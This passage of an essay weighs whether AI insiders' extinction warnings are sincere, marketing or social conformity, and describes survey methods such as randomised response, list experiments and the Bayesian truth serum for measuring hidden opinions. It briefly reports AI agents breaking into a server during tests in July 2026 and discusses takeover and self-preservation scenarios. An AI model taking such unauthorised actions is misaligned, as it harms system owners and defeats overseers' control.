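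A company can also benefit from a sincere warning, so showing that warnings are profitable doesn't show that anyone is exaggerating. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and her employer promotes her interviews because they make its models sound formidable. The public may hear too much from people like her, but she has reported her belief accurately.

### Advertising a product's power

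Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied the idea to the September 2026 warnings. He argued that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio's Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar argument. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

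The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger supported him. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among editors at the news site TechCrunch, reports Kirsten Korosec's argument that people fear losing control only of a powerful model, so every alarming report also suggests to investors that the technology is advanced. In an ordinary market such a danger would lower a company's value, but she thought investors might pay more for an AI company because of it. She did not think that companies had planned all the warnings as marketing, and she accepted that many of the people giving them were probably worried.

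Seymour, too, believes that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He objects to the extinction scenario on technical grounds, arguing that a language model is a fixed function with no goals of its own, and that a researcher who talks about its "goal" is only describing a regularity in its output. In his view, the scenario treats that regularity as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. But an AI agent can break into a server without having goals in Seymour's sense, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. His argument bears more on how far such behaviour could go than on whether it can happen.

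It is also unclear whether the warnings helped Anthropic with investors. Yann LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and does not fear extinction. But he told Forlini (2026) that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's post could complicate the share sale.

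The warnings also brought Anthropic political trouble. A senior Pentagon official dismissed them as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 5 October to ask how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That valuation fits Korosec's theory, but investors may have expected revenue to keep growing quickly. A fair test would compare investors' offers just before and just after a warning, when there was no other important news about the company.

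Seymour described Hubinger's post as officially approved, while Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, thought no public relations team would have approved it. The post's content supports Hall's view, because Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a company would be unlikely to advertise that.

### Winning rules that favour large companies

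Regulation can help a large company compete when compliance costs every company about the same amount. If a law requires each developer to spend $20 million on safety tests, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay, while a start-up with $10 million will have to close. The large company may welcome such a law, and fear of extinction gives legislators a reason to pass it.

Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team, is the best-known computer scientist to make this accusation. He told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were spreading fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again using fear to gain publicity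 and influence regulation.

Ng had worked with Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in their careers, so he knew some of the people he was accusing. However, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that her outlet had found imitation rather than coordination behind the latest wave of warnings. Companies with the same interests might issue similar warnings without coordinating, but the finding is evidence against an organised campaign.

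In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety rules on developers of the most expensive AI models. This is some evidence against Ng's theory that the largest companies want strict regulation. His supporters could reply that companies want to write the rules themselves and oppose any they don't control. But if both supporting and opposing a bill count as evidence of the same motive, companies' positions on bills can't test the theory. Looking at who would bear a bill's costs is more informative. SB 1047 would have placed most of them on large developers, which made it a poor way to keep out smaller competitors. The large companies' opposition therefore shows little about how they would treat a law that mainly hurt start-ups.

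Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development is harder to interpret, because a slowdown would delay the better models that Anthropic hopes to sell but might also protect its lead over smaller rivals. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes The Guardian's report that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against him at the same conference: "Run as fast as you can." Huang would lose from a slowdown, since he sells the chips on which companies train their models.

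### Attention, funding and distraction

LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. Many safety researchers do depend on donors who worry about catastrophe. A non-profit researcher who concludes that the danger is small gives those donors less reason to pay her salary, so she may hesitate to publish that conclusion, or avoid reaching it. Money is a weaker explanation for the concern of people like Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who put their equity at risk, though someone may give up money for influence or attention.

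Other critics object that the warnings distract from more immediate problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. But he defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and thought Coxon could testify to thinking that was common, though presumably not universal, at OpenAI and Anthropic. A critic can therefore reject a prediction and still accept that the people making it are sincere.

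Security experts put more weight on the incidents that have already happened. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that these had generally been security incidents and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring. Existing defences were designed to stop human attackers, who have to sleep, and she expected thousands of coordinated agents to get through eventually. Neither expert accused Coxon of exaggerating. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and thought alignment looked much harder than his own work. Both companies sell security services, so they also stand to gain from how people interpret the incidents.

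LeCun is more dismissive. He says the agents did exactly what people asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are entirely preventable. He may be right about the causes, but we still would not know how dangerous the same carelessness would be with more capable agents.

### Fitting in with worried colleagues

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, rejects both the extinction scenario and the commercial explanation for it. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. He says the alarm concerns only a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run for days without supervision. He expects such agents to do a lot of harm but does not believe they can become superintelligent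 on their own.

Newport thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue for ideological reasons, because many people there believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. The companies would probably dispute the revenue claim, because customers pay for agents that can work unsupervised for longer. If Newport is right about the ideology, though, the staff are sincere. LeCun also implies that Amodei is sincere when he calls him "deluded".

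There is some evidence of sincere distress among AI staff. According to Forlini, the Financial Times reported that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People are unlikely to seek counselling for commercial reasons, such as promoting a share sale. The report doesn't show how common this fear is, and the fear could be sincere but mistaken.

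When a group rewards a belief, its members can come to hold it sincerely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote in a forum comment that he had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His greatest worry about his own beliefs was that he might have held very different ones in a different social environment.

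MacAskill's experience is the reverse of David Krueger's in Montreal, where worry was the unpopular view. Social pressure towards worry is harder to detect than deliberate marketing. An executive who exaggerates to impress investors knows what she thinks and might admit it in an anonymous survey. But a new employee who starts by echoing her colleagues' fears may come to share them, as the Princeton men did with drinking, and would then give the same answer anonymously as in public.

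### Views that came before the money

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the commercial explanations "clearly false". His best evidence comes from dated records. On 27 October 2013 Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said that he worked mainly on safety and hoped that competing organisations could cooperate.

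That same year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how they might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. He later told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. The presentation shows that some people at OpenAI discussed the danger internally, not only in public. Hedley's recollection suggests that others there cared much more about competition.

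Altman's record is more ambiguous. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI company to advertise yet, but he may already have been thinking of starting one, and fear of what Google might do with AI would later help OpenAI recruit. In November 2023, when OpenAI was a famous and valuable company, he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. If warnings were good for business, he had more reason than ever to give them. A cynic could answer that he at first needed fear to attract staff and donors and later needed calm to attract customers. He may also have changed his mind.

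Early statements show that a person once held a belief without a commercial motive, but not that they still hold it as strongly. Such statements are better evidence about Amodei's beliefs than about Altman's, because Amodei has given similar warnings for more than a decade.

Alexander also points out that researchers outside the companies are worried. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their answers show that the concern does not depend on owning shares in an AI company, but a particular executive could still be less worried than the academics and be exaggerating. Alexander adds that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one, though the survey did not measure how often either group does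 so.

The heads of several larger companies have played the danger down, which suggests that frightening people is not clearly the best way to sell AI. Huang called talk of extinction "complete nonsense", according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described fears of an AI takeover as more hysterical than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped.

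Critics can still argue that the strategy suits specialised companies such as Anthropic, which sell themselves on being careful, better than it suits a chipmaker. People who dismiss the risk also have commercial motives. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and frightened legislators would hurt Nvidia's sales. We cannot discount one side's statements because of its financial interests and accept the other's at face value.

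### Doubters who stay silent

A sceptic may censor herself if her colleagues expect her to be worried. Suppose an engineer joins a company whose safety staff say that AI could kill everyone. She thinks the chance is negligible, but she keeps quiet because she doesn't want to seem naive or careless. If many sceptics do the same, the result could be pluralistic ignorance, with each underestimating how many colleagues share her doubts.

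MacAskill gives the most direct first-hand description of such pressure. He wrote that people who think the end of the world is imminent may regard someone who disagrees as useless, or even harmful for spreading misinformation. He also wrote that core researchers in effective altruism were often much more uncertain than "the vibe" suggested. Most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to the movement, were in his words "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. Members who judged the movement by its general mood would have overestimated how worried its researchers were. However, this was MacAskill's impression of his colleagues' beliefs, and he did not say that they were hiding them.

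In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described what happened when they wrote a paper criticising the methods of research on existential risk. They lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. MacAskill replied that he was sorry people had discouraged them, and offered to fund critical work. Cremer and Kemp did publish the paper, and it was not aimed at the belief that AI is dangerous. Their account shows that critics had reason to expect trouble, but it does not show how many stayed silent.

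Less direct evidence comes from *speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, in which someone who had moved to Berkeley to work on the forum LessWrong said they had repeatedly heard that people there were reluctant to voice disagreements or criticism. These reports were second-hand and were not specifically about AI risk.

Two sets of interviews found more doubt than outsiders might expect. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with 22 effective altruists who either found it implausible that general AI would cause extinction or thought the movement overrated AI safety. Some argued that current methods lack an essential ingredient of intelligence. Others thought that an AI would need physical resources it could not acquire without people noticing. The interviewees seem sincere, but 55 per cent did not work with AI at all. They had also answered open invitations on Reddit,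 Facebook and Slack, which would tend to miss people determined to hide their doubts.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think.

None of these accounts comes from a sceptic at a frontier AI company who admits to having hidden her doubts. First-hand evidence of hidden doubt is therefore very limited, even more so than evidence of hidden concern, which at least includes Geoffrey Hinton's admission that he censored himself at Google. A sceptic also has less reason to confess later, since few newspapers would report that someone had left an AI company because she was not worried. Some researchers in industry certainly do have doubts.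 O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, although their survey did not separate frontier AI companies from other firms.

### A few loud voices

Selective quotation can also make researchers seem more worried than they are. In their original report on the University College London survey, O’Donovan and colleagues wrote that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, they meant some heads of AI companies, evangelists for the technology and self-proclaimed experts. This group includes both people who overpromise and people who are too fearful.

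The survey supports the claim about a wide range of views. More respondents named hype as their main worry (5.1 per cent) than existential risk. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10 per cent worried most about hype, compared with 2 per cent of those who did. Hype was also a more common main worry in firms (7 per cent) than elsewhere (4 per cent), which suggests that not all company staff are happy to promote it.

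The claim that powerful people drown out the others needs different evidence. One would have to count who appears in news reports and parliamentary hearings, and compare their views with those of researchers in general. The collected answers also predate AI models that reason step by step, so the most vocal people in 2026 may be closer to or further from the field's current opinion than the answers suggest.

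### What each explanation predicts

Some researchers may hide their concern, some may overstate it, and others may sincerely disagree about the risk. These explanations predict different results when the pressure to speak a certain way changes.

Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at AI developers are generally more concerned seems to bear on this, but it is his impression, and he did not report surveying a sample of staff at each level. Senior people may have told him more because he is a safety researcher, or they may express their fears more freely because their jobs are secure. To distinguish the three explanations, a survey would have to compare what people at each level believe with what they say in public, because senior staff might be more worried under any of them.

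| Evidence | If concern is hidden | If concern is overstated | If people sincerely disagree | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous surveys | People report more worry than they express in public | People report less worry than they express in public | Answers vary widely but match public statements | Partly. Surveys show widely varying views, but none matches answers to the same people's public statements |
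| Statements after leaving | People voice stronger fears soon after leaving, without new evidence | People sound calmer or admit that they exaggerated | People mostly repeat what they said before | A few cases. Hinton and Jan Leike voiced stronger criticism or concern. None of the six well-known leavers discussed earlier admitted exaggerating |
| Leaked internal messages | Staff express more fear to each other than to the press | Staff doubt the danger in private or discuss warnings as publicity | Staff make the same arguments in private and in public | Very little. Hedley's 2017 presentation shows internal concern at OpenAI, but no large set of recent messages is public |
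| Differences by seniority | The gap between private worry and public calm is widest among staff with most to lose | Staff who gain most from the company's success exaggerate most | Worry may vary with seniority, but private and public views match at every level | Not measured inside frontier AI companies. Marks's remark is testimony. Among authors surveyed by AI Impacts, seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes |

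## Methods for measuring opinions people hide

Social scientists have developed indirect questions for people who do not trust a survey's promise of anonymity. Researchers can use the answers to estimate how common an opinion is in a group without anyone having to admit to holding it. They have studied racial prejudice, wartime sexual violence and support for insurgents this way. Other methods ask people directly for their opinion, but also have them guess what others will say and use the guesses to reward honesty. All figures in the worked examples are hypothetical.

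### Randomised response

Stanley Warner introduced randomised response in 1965, according to *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013). In one simple version, each respondent tosses a coin that nobody else sees. If it lands heads, she says "yes" whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she truthfully answers a question such as "Do you think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction?" A "yes" therefore doesn't show what she believes.

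Suppose 65 per cent of respondents say yes. The half who got heads account for 50 percentage points of this. The other 15 points come from the half who got tails, so 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent, of that half agreed. The coin divided people at random, so 30 per cent is also the estimate for the whole group.

This version gives less protection to people who disagree than to people who agree. Only someone who got tails and disagrees will say "no", so a "no" reveals her opinion. At a company where sceptics hide their doubts, the method would expose them. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes a version that avoids this problem, in which some respondents instead answer a harmless question, such as whether a second coin came up heads. A "no" may then mean only that the second coin came up tails.

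Respondents also have to follow the instructions. A sceptic who gets heads may dislike saying yes to a claim about extinction, even though the instructions require it. If a fifth of those who got heads said no, the share of yes answers would fall from 65 to 55 per cent, and the estimate from 30 to 10 per cent.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a few ordinary statements, such as "I reviewed more than five papers last year". The other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.4 comes from the sensitive statement, so about 40 per cent of people agree with it.

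The method dates from 1984, according to *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023), which used it to estimate how many people had thought about leaving their partner. It works only if people count honestly and if the sensitive statement does not change their answers to the others. A statement about extinction might, for example, make a respondent less willing to agree that AI will be good for medicine. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) found that comparing the two averages generally gives a biased estimate when people misreport.

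The estimates are also imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 20 percentage points. If the estimate were 40 per cent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, so either a small minority or a clear majority could hold the view.

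Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 3,100 people in each group. Even the 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey, split into two groups, would give a margin of about 7 points. Groups of about 200 are more typical of surveys in this field. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tested how people would respond if a company's AI model seemed to have experiences, with 168 to 179 AI researchers in each of three groups.

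A respondent who reports agreeing with every statement on a list that includes the sensitive one reveals her view of it. Researchers therefore choose the ordinary statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) shows that this can work, since only about 1 per cent of respondents whose list included the sensitive statement reported agreeing with all four statements.

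Part of the same study used a double list, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears on the first for some people and on the second for others. Averaging the estimates from the two lists reduces the margin of error. For 400 respondents whose answers to the two lists are unrelated, it falls from 20 points to about 14.

Researchers can also combine a list experiment with a direct question, as in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013). Suppose 25 per cent openly agree that the risk is serious, and the list experiment suggests that a fifth of the remaining 75 per cent also agree. Those 15 points bring the estimate to 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody falsely claims to agree. That assumption is reasonable for tax evasion, but less so at a company where colleagues expect each other to be worried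 about AI.

The table shows how much precision each method loses by protecting privacy when 400 people take part and 40 per cent of them agree with the sensitive statement.

| Method | Margin of error | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct anonymous question | 5 points | People trust the anonymity |
| Randomised response with a coin | 9 points | People obey the coin, and answer truthfully when it tells them to |
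| Double list | 14 points | People count honestly, and the sensitive statement does not affect the other answers |
| Single list | 20 points | The same as for a double list |

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, a scoring method that makes honesty the highest-scoring strategy even when nobody can check what a person really thinks. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted.

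Suppose 30 per cent of researchers say that the risk of extinction is at least 10 per cent, but respondents predicted, on average, that 15 per cent would. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so those who said yes get ln(30/15), or about 0.69, and those who said no get ln(70/85), or about −0.19. Prelec's formula uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which is close to the ordinary average when predictions are similar. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

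People can expect an honest answer to score well because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose worried researchers guess that 25 per cent of the field is worried, while calm ones guess 10 per cent. A worried researcher expects calm colleagues to guess lower than she does, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, and therefore to score well. A calm researcher expects 90 per cent to say "no" and worried colleagues to predict fewer, so she expects "no" to score well.

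The scoring can work even under pluralistic ignorance. In the earlier example of five researchers who all guessed too low, the more worried ones still guessed higher than the others, which is the pattern the method needs. The method would fail if worried researchers felt so isolated that they guessed lower than their calm colleagues.

Prelec's proof also requires a large sample, honest answers from the other respondents, and that everyone start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, then update them based on their own view. The reward must also outweigh any fear of answering honestly, so a few dollars will not be enough for a researcher who thinks an honest answer could lose her a job.

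Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people which items they recognised. These questions make a good test because researchers can include invented items, which nobody can honestly claim to recognise. Researchers cannot check private opinions about extinction in this way.

A related method, the "surprisingly popular" rule, selects the answer to a factual question that more people give than people predicted. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published it in 2017, in a paper listed on MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 per cent say "yes", but on average they predict that 75 per cent will. "No" then gets 35 per cent of the answers against a predicted 25 per cent, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because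 the capital is Harrisburg. The prediction for "yes" is too high because people who answer "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and even people who know the capital expect many others to get it wrong.

The rule relies on better-informed people knowing what mistake others commonly make. On extinction from AI, researchers disagree about who is better informed, and nobody can look up the correct answer. The rule also needs a gap between predicted and actual agreement, and in the NLP Community Metasurvey that gap was only one point on the question about catastrophe.

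### Psychologists and questionable research practices

The best-known use of the truth serum on scientists is John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. The anonymous survey asked which of ten practices they had engaged in, ranging from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data.

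John and colleagues promised every respondent a donation to charity. They told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by an algorithm published in the journal *Science*. They gave this group a link to the article but did not explain the formula. They told the other group only that a donation would be made.

The incentive had the largest relative effect on the practices that respondents found hardest to defend. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted rose from 27 to 35 per cent, and admissions of stopping data collection early after getting the desired result rose from 15.6 to 22.5 per cent. Only these last two increases were statistically significant after John and colleagues corrected for making ten comparisons.

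Excluding falsification, the average admission rate was 33.0 per cent without the incentive and 36.6 per cent with it, so an ordinary anonymous question drew most of the admissions that the truth serum did. John and colleagues could not tell whether the extra admissions came from the incentive or from the explicit request to be truthful.

Respondents estimated how many other psychologists had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. The second estimate provided another way to calculate how common a practice was. If 20 per cent admit to something, and respondents think only half of those who did it would say so, the true figure may be 40 per cent. This calculation depends on respondents knowing how honest their colleagues are, and they may not know.

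The format of the question made more difference than the truth serum did. In a smaller survey at a conference, 133 behavioural researchers answered questions about 25 practices. Those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently, people who had done something once or twice answered no when the only choices were yes and no. A survey that asks AI researchers whether they have ever held back a view could miss many who have, for the same reason.

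About two-thirds of John and colleagues' respondents admitted to leaving measurements out of a paper, but later studies produced lower figures. Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) used different wording and a different definition of prevalence, and found that fewer than 10 per cent of German psychologists did this. Agnoli and colleagues (2017) repeated the original survey in Italy, where 47.9 per cent of respondents admitted to it.

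A method that produces more expressions of concern about AI risk is not necessarily closer to the truth, because some researchers may gain by sounding worried and others by sounding calm. John and colleagues, who studied misconduct, assumed that higher figures were more accurate because people rarely confess to misconduct they have not committed.

### Psychologists and taboo conclusions

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, studied opinions instead of misconduct and asked about self-censorship directly. They first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions psychologists considered taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors to take an anonymous survey about ten of these conclusions, mostly about sex, race or politics. Of those invited, 470 answered at least some of it. For each conclusion, professors rated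 from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their view if it came up at a conference or in another professional setting.

On nine of the ten conclusions, professors who were more confident that the conclusion was true were also more reluctant to speak (correlations of 0.15 to 0.50). The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who disbelieved it were more reluctant (−0.56). The survey could therefore detect which side of a dispute was holding back.

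AI researchers could answer the same two questions about extinction, one on what they believe and one on how reluctant they are to share it. A positive correlation would suggest that worried researchers hold back more, and a negative one that sceptics do. But if the most worried and the most sceptical were both reluctant, the correlation could be near zero even though many people were hiding their views. The analysis would therefore need a plot of reluctance against belief as well as the correlation.

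Professors who probably had tenure reported about as much self-censorship as the others (40.0 versus 40.6 out of 100). They most feared attacks on social media, ostracism and insulting labels, which tenure does not prevent. This is evidence against the assumption that job security would free worried AI researchers to speak, although the untenured group may have included people in many different positions.

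Professors gave little support to ostracising colleagues who draw taboo conclusions (14.6 out of 100), yet they rated their own risk of ostracism at 54.8. Clark and colleagues suggest that professors may have overestimated how many of their peers favour ostracism, or may have been reacting to the few who do. They did not ask professors to estimate their peers' views, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

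Only about a tenth of those invited took part in the anonymous online survey, and Clark and colleagues warn that some participants may still have concealed their views. They suggest handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them the next day in sealed envelopes, which might reassure people who do not trust a web link.

### Climate scientists and their colleagues' expectations

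Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked scientists about their peers in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*. They contacted 909 people who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and 211 completed the survey in late 2022. Respondents estimated four future outcomes and then predicted their colleagues' average answer for each. The five whose predictions were most accurate could each direct $100 to a charity of their choice. Researchers can reward accuracy on these predictions because they can check them against the group's answers, which they can't do with private beliefs.

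| Outcome | Median personal estimate | Median guess about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum warming by 2100 | 2.7°C | 2.7°C |
| Chance of reaching 3°C by 2100 | 50% | 50% |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide emissions | 2075 | 2070 |
| Carbon dioxide removed in 2050 | 5 billion tonnes | 6 billion tonnes |

The climate scientists correctly estimated their colleagues' views on temperature, the most alarming subject, and slightly overestimated their colleagues' optimism on the other two outcomes. Wynes and colleagues see the overestimates as possible weak evidence that climate scientists avoid sharing alarming predictions and so seem more hopeful than they are, though any such effect was small.

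IPCC authors' own estimates correlated with their guesses about their colleagues' estimates, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.78. Those with extreme views therefore tended to think they were nearer the average than they were. This is the false consensus effect, which the Bayesian truth serum depends on. The finding suggests that the truth serum could work among experts who make forecasts, though AI researchers may be less familiar with each other's views than IPCC authors are.

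### The closest evidence on AI researchers

No published study appears to have used randomised response, a list experiment or the Bayesian truth serum to measure what AI researchers think about catastrophic risk. The closest list experiment surveyed AI models. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three models how many statements on a list they agreed with, running each version of the list 100 times. All three showed some approval of mass surveillance. To check whether a longer list raised the count by itself, he also added a plainly false statement, "The Sun rises in the West", and the count did not rise. A survey of people could include the same check.

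Anonymous estimates have also been compared informally with named ones. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reported a median probability of 30 per cent for an existential catastrophe because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. In the comments, one reader found the survey's results higher than most of about 15 earlier estimates, many of them given publicly by people at the same organisations.

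Another commenter described unintentionally softening his own estimates. He had twice given unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people he thought high numbers would put off, and noticed only afterwards.

But three earlier anonymous surveys also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity cannot be the whole explanation. One of them, with 75 respondents, found a median of 10 per cent for a broader question that included deliberate misuse of AI. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, which is known for its pessimism, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. That survey also offered fourteen answers below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low numbers seem more normal. To isolate the effect of anonymity, a study would have to put the same question to similar people and change only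 who would see the answer.

### A feasible study

Such a study could start with a neutral invitation to recent authors at the main AI conferences. Once people had agreed to take part, the organisers would randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would answer knowing that their names and answers would be published. The second would answer the same question anonymously. The third would answer a double list containing the same statement, for example that AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

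Suppose 20 per cent agree under their own names, 30 per cent agree anonymously, and the list gives an estimate of 40 per cent. The gap between the first two figures would suggest that some people hide their concern in public, and the gap between the last two would suggest that some do not trust anonymous surveys either. If 40 per cent agreed by name but only 30 per cent anonymously, some people would seem to be overstating their concern. If all three figures were close, most researchers would probably be saying what they think.

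With 400 people in each of the first two groups, the margin of error for the gap between them would be about 6 points. The list group would need around 2,000 people for a margin of about 8 points on the second gap. The total of 2,800 is almost exactly the number AI Impacts recruited in 2023, so the study is feasible for the field as a whole, but it would detect only fairly large differences.

People in the named group might quit when they learned that their answers would be public. The organisers should report how many people quit in each group, because if they compared only those who stayed, they would miss the effect they were looking for. They would also have to publish the names as promised, or they would learn only how people respond to a false threat.

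Two further questions would be easy to add. To test for pluralistic ignorance, the survey could ask all respondents to predict the anonymous result, with a reward for accuracy like the one Wynes and colleagues offered. It could also ask how often in the past year they had avoided expressing concern about AI risk for fear of the consequences, and how often they had avoided expressing doubt, with answers from "never" to "frequently".

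Indirect questions would not help with people who ignore the invitation or have no settled opinion. They are least suited to frontier AI companies, where fear of being identified may be greatest. At a company with 400 researchers, a double list would have a margin of error of at least about 14 points even if everyone replied. An independent organisation might learn more at these companies by asking a direct question on unmarked paper, as Clark and colleagues propose, and combining the answers from several companies so that no employer could pick out its own staff's answers.

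## How unspoken views distort what an assessment calls consensus

A scientific assessment draws on published work and comments on its drafts to describe how far experts agree. If researchers who hold one opinion speak up less often than those who hold the opposite one, the assessment can accurately report every statement its writers find and still get the balance of opinion wrong.

### The arithmetic of apparent agreement

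Suppose a share *p* of researchers is concerned about catastrophic risk. Each concerned researcher has a probability *a* of saying so in public, and each unconcerned researcher has a probability *b* of publicly saying the opposite. Among those who speak, the concerned share is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

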